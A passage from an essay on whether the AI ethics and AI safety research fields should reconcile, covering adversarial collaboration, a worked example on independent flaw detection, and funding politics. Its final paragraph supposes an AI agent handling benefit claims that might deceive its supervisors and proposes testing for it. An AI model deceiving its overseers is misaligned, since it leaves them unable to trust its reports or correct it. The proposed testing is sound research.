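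Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had similar results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 researchers from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Conflicts were mostly minor, and most participants thought the research was of very high quality, though it took more effort than usual. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects. People whose collaborations had collapsed did not reply, and they might have described the conflicts differently.

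### Is reconciliation desirable?

Psychologists who study contact between ethnic groups can usually assume that less hostility is an improvement. That assumption is less reliable for groups defined by what their members think and do. An ethics researcher may have concluded, after years of reading, that warnings of extinction are false and help AI companies sell their products, while a safety researcher may have concluded that ridiculing those warnings is making a catastrophe more likely. If either is right, warmer feelings toward the other group would not correct a prejudice, and could make that researcher more likely to drop an important criticism.

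The argument for joint work starts from the problems both fields study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of working out how machines reason, which safety and ethics researchers study separately. Researchers who work separately can rediscover each other's methods without noticing, and can miss problems that lie between their fields. They can also come to believe caricatures, such as that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist or that every ethics researcher denies that AI is becoming more capable.

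Yet independent work has value because one field can find flaws that the other misses. Suppose each field has a 70% chance of finding any given flaw in an AI system, independently of the other. Both would miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so at least one would find 91% of flaws. A merged field with a single set of methods would have to find 91% to do as well. If it found only 80%, the merger would have made AI less safe, even if everyone in the new field got on perfectly.

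Merging the fields can uncover more flaws if some are visible only to people who combine both fields' methods. Suppose that 20 flaws in 100 are of this kind. The separate fields find 91% of the other 80, or about 73, while the merged field finds 80 of the 100. With these detection rates, merging is better once more than about 12 flaws in 100 need both kinds of expertise. The 91% also assumes that the two fields miss flaws independently. If both test systems only in English, they will miss many of the same flaws, and keeping them apart will help less.

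The real figures are unknown, but the example shows that people who disagree about merging the fields should try to find out how many problems need both fields and how different the fields' blind spots are.

Keeping the two fields separate could also protect research from politics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that avoiding the dispute can shield institutions' funding from polarization. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's work but kept security, which shows how one subject can survive when another loses support. The protection is limited, since the Trump administration removed both fields' terms from its instructions to research partners.

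Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that confrontation, at its best, can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative and how money influences debate. The 2023 pause letter cited Stochastic Parrots, and the paper's authors objected publicly that it opposed the claim it was cited for. Colleagues anxious to preserve good relations might have sent a private email instead, and most readers of the letter would never have learned of the mistake. Avoiding conflict can also deprive a weaker group of bargaining power. But confrontation does harm when it targets people rather than claims. Accusing a field's founders of malign intent, for example, gives its members little reason to examine their methods.

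People use "reconciliation" to mean three different outcomes, and these considerations affect the case for each differently. Less hostility is the easiest to defend, provided that researchers continue to criticize each other's work. Regular cooperation makes sense on problems that need both fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose nothing beyond that. Merging into one group is the hardest to defend, because it puts independent methods at risk and many of the gains from joint work do not require it.

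Adversarial collaboration may suit the two communities better than a friendlier but vaguer partnership. Suppose researchers from both fields disagree about whether an AI agent that handles benefit claims is more likely to discriminate or to deceive its supervisors. They could agree on the tests in advance, run them together and publish separate interpretations. Each side would still have an incentive to look for the other's errors, and neither would have to pretend the results had changed its mind.
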